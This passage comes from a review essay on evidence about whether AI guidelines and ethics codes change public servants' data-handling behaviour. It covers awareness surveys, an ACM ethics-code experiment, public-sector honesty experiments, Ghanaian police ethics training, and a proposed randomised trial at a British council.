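The studies in the review cited workforce capacity and literacy more often than any other contextual factor, which supports the British interviewees' complaint about skills. But while some courses helped staff interpret an AI system's output, others made staff rely on AI more and weakened their oversight. A course that mainly demonstrates what a tool can do might well have that second effect. The benefits agency's caseworkers would need practice in spotting wrong flags.

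Gagua and colleagues conclude that an intervention works when it becomes part of an organisation's roles and routines. This is plausible but could be circular, because if an assessment changes decisions, a researcher is likely to say that the organisation had embedded it. To avoid this, a study would have to record, before looking at the result, who must read the assessment and what they can block.

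### How many public servants know the guidelines

A guideline is unlikely to become part of an organisation's routine if nobody there has heard of it. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* The sample included 999 people in the UK, 950 in the US, 845 in South Africa and 568 in seven EU countries. Respondents saw the names of about a dozen guidelines, policies and laws and reported which ones they knew.

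| Respondents | Text | Share who said they knew it |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Generative AI Framework for HM Government | 8% |
| US | The same UK framework | 9% |
| US | AI Research Innovation and Accountability Act | 8% |
| EU | EU AI Act | 25% |
| South Africa | National AI Policy Framework | Nearly 50% |

The British framework, the Playbook's predecessor, had been out for just over a year. Only 21% of the British respondents worked in central government, for which the framework was written, while 47% worked in local government. The 8% therefore doesn't measure how well the framework reached its main audience. But it is consistent with the British interviews, which found that council staff used chatbots with little knowledge of the rules.

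The American figure for the same British framework casts doubt on the whole table, because it is unlikely that more public servants in the US than in the UK had read a British government document. Some people probably ticked a title because it sounded familiar or because they didn't want to seem uninformed. If so, the 8% in the UK may mostly reflect guesses, and real awareness could be lower.

In every profession except technology, more than half of respondents knew none of the texts. Frontline workers knew fewer of them than other staff did, although they were slightly more likely to use generative AI. Supervisors knew more. Esnaashari and colleagues suggest sending guidance through supervisors and attaching it to the tools people use.

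More than 70% of the staff worried about the security and privacy of AI systems, and more than half thought there wasn't enough guidance. Meanwhile, the share of British respondents using generative AI had risen to 55%, from 22% in the team's 2023 survey. In the EU sample, 65% used it, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a similar gap from 31 interviews in eight administrations. Staff used the tools daily, while most organisations were still working out how to manage them.

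Employers could close the gap with their own rules, which caseworkers can follow without knowing which national guideline inspired them. But many employers have none. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) surveyed about 224 people who use ChatGPT at work. Of these, 103 said their organisation had a policy on it, and only 43 reported an explicit ban on entering personal information.

The public sector survey has other limits. Its respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they may be unusually comfortable with technology. The questions were in English in every country, and the results are unweighted. The South African sample was younger and had more supervisors and technology staff, which may partly explain its high awareness. Most importantly, nobody observed what the respondents typed into a chatbot. South Africans reported the greatest knowledge of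 guidelines and the greatest use of AI, but we can't tell from the survey whether they handled personal data more carefully.

### The 2018 experiment on a code of ethics

Hagendorff's pessimism about guidelines draws on an experiment that tested whether people make different decisions when they do see the text. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The ACM, an association of computing professionals, was revising its code of ethics at the time.

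The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was the backbone, and showed them a short version of it with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, mostly based on real dilemmas, and for each one chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

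McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any scenario. They checked how long the students had spent with the code, and leaving out the two who had barely looked at it didn't change the result.

The experiment tested only whether a specific code adds anything to a general message that the company cares about ethics, because the comparison group had heard that message too. On the scenario about collecting user data, 29% of the people with the code chose the first option, against 41% of those without it. With only 168 participants, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance, but the experiment couldn't rule out a real effect of that size either. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier experiments in other fields that found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, and two that found no effect.

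One result suggests that people learn more from scandals than from principles. Researchers gave students a scenario resembling the Volkswagen case, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story was willing to write such software, while some of the others were. But the researchers didn't control which students knew the story, so the difference may simply be that students who follow the news are more cautious.

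The experiment's findings apply only partly to civil servants. The ACM does not employ its members, whereas a government guideline comes from an official's superiors and often restates a legal duty. An official also rarely decides alone in a few minutes. A transfer of tax records involves lawyers, managers and suppliers over several months, and any of them could cite the guideline. These differences might make a guideline more effective in government. But officials under pressure to cut fraud have much more at stake than participants in an online questionnaire, and might ignore a rule they would support in a hypothetical case.

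### Newer experiments

Later experiments have measured how public employees actually behave, although they didn't test AI guidelines. In *Public sector culture does not increase honest behavior*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Tepe and colleagues (2026) studied 2,827 public employees in Germany, Israel, Italy, Sweden and the UK. They reminded a randomly chosen group of their identity as public servants, then had everyone play a game in which they could earn money by lying. The reminder made people report a stronger motivation to serve the public but didn't make them more honest. The researchers recommend relying on measures such as monitoring and audits instead of culture.

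The five experiments show that a message can change what public servants say about their values without changing what they do, so how staff feel about a guideline may not show whether it works. Participants in UNESCO's trials called its assessment transformative, perhaps sincerely, but their praise doesn't establish that their practice changed.

A more intensive approach had better results in Ghana. For *Proud to Belong*, Harris, Borcan and colleagues (2025) randomly chose 21 of 32 police districts in the Accra region. About half of the traffic officers in those districts attended two days of ethics training, where they discussed why they had joined the police and practised difficult situations. They later received a pin and a certificate. Twenty months after the training, the researchers phoned officers, asked them to flip a coin four times and paid them for each tail they reported. Officers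 from the chosen districts cheated less than those from the other districts.

Their conduct at work improved only briefly. In the 17 districts with usable records, officers in the chosen districts filed more cases and sent more to court, but mostly in the first three months. Harris and colleagues suggest that the training needed reinforcement or that coworkers and superiors resisted. Junior officers in the chosen districts were also less likely to win promotion. This counts against the idea that a guideline gives staff grounds to object, because a junior analyst who cites it may also hurt their career.

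Bribery differs from careless handling of data because an official who pastes case notes into a chatbot usually gains only time. But the pattern resembles the Delft finding on impact assessments, where an early improvement faded in daily work.

Information about law may influence attitudes more than a code does. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned more than 1,000 American managers to see different proposed AI regulations. The information made managers consider privacy and safety more important and made them less inclined to adopt AI. The study again measured stated intentions, by asking managers to estimate how many business processes they would use AI in over the next year (Brookings, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*).

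None of these experiments gave civil servants an AI guideline and then observed how they handled personal data.

### Why the evidence rarely shows cause

Without such experiments, researchers must compare agencies before and after a guideline, or agencies with and without one. Both comparisons are hard to interpret because other changes usually happen around the same time. The Dutch assessment, register and framework followed a scandal that brought down a government, and fines and parliamentary questions came in the same years. If a Dutch agency now collects less data, its staff may be following the framework, or they may be reacting to what happened to the tax authority.

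Money causes a similar problem. An agency with a good legal team and a healthy budget is likely both to adopt a guideline early and to handle data well, so the guideline could appear to have improved its conduct even if it had no effect. Gagua and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors like this may account for the patterns in their review, and they offer their own explanations as plausible, not proven.

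Cross-country research also measures documents more easily than practice. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* announced an index for which local experts in 135 countries, one per country, collected evidence on AI governance. Where a country had an active framework on a topic, the experts found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases. But "implementation" could mean a budget, a consultation or a new oversight body, none of which shows that an agency treated anyone's data differently. The index also covers rules for private companies, so the 55% isn't specific to government's own AI.

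Evaluators understandably count such things, which are easier to check than changes in practice. Australia's digital agency could compare a list of agencies with a list of web pages. To learn whether a statement had changed how claimants' records were used, it would have needed project plans, access logs and interviews at each agency. According to the OECD, only 10 of 36 governments had measured the financial or other impact of any AI system they used. Of the 30 with an oversight or advisory body for AI, 27 had one that wrote guidelines or codes of conduct, while auditing and enforcement were less common.

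A fairly cheap trial could give better evidence. Suppose a British council plans to introduce an approved chatbot but can't train everyone at once. It could choose at random which teams get the chatbot first, and have supervisors briefly explain the rule about personal data to half of those teams. The council's network already records visits to public chatbots, so it could compare the teams after one month and again after six. A scandal or a new law during the trial would affect all the teams, and random selection would make it unlikely that one group got all the best-run teams. The records wouldn't show what staff had typed, but they would show whether the briefing reduced visits to public chatbots more than the approved tool did alone, and whether the effect lasted.
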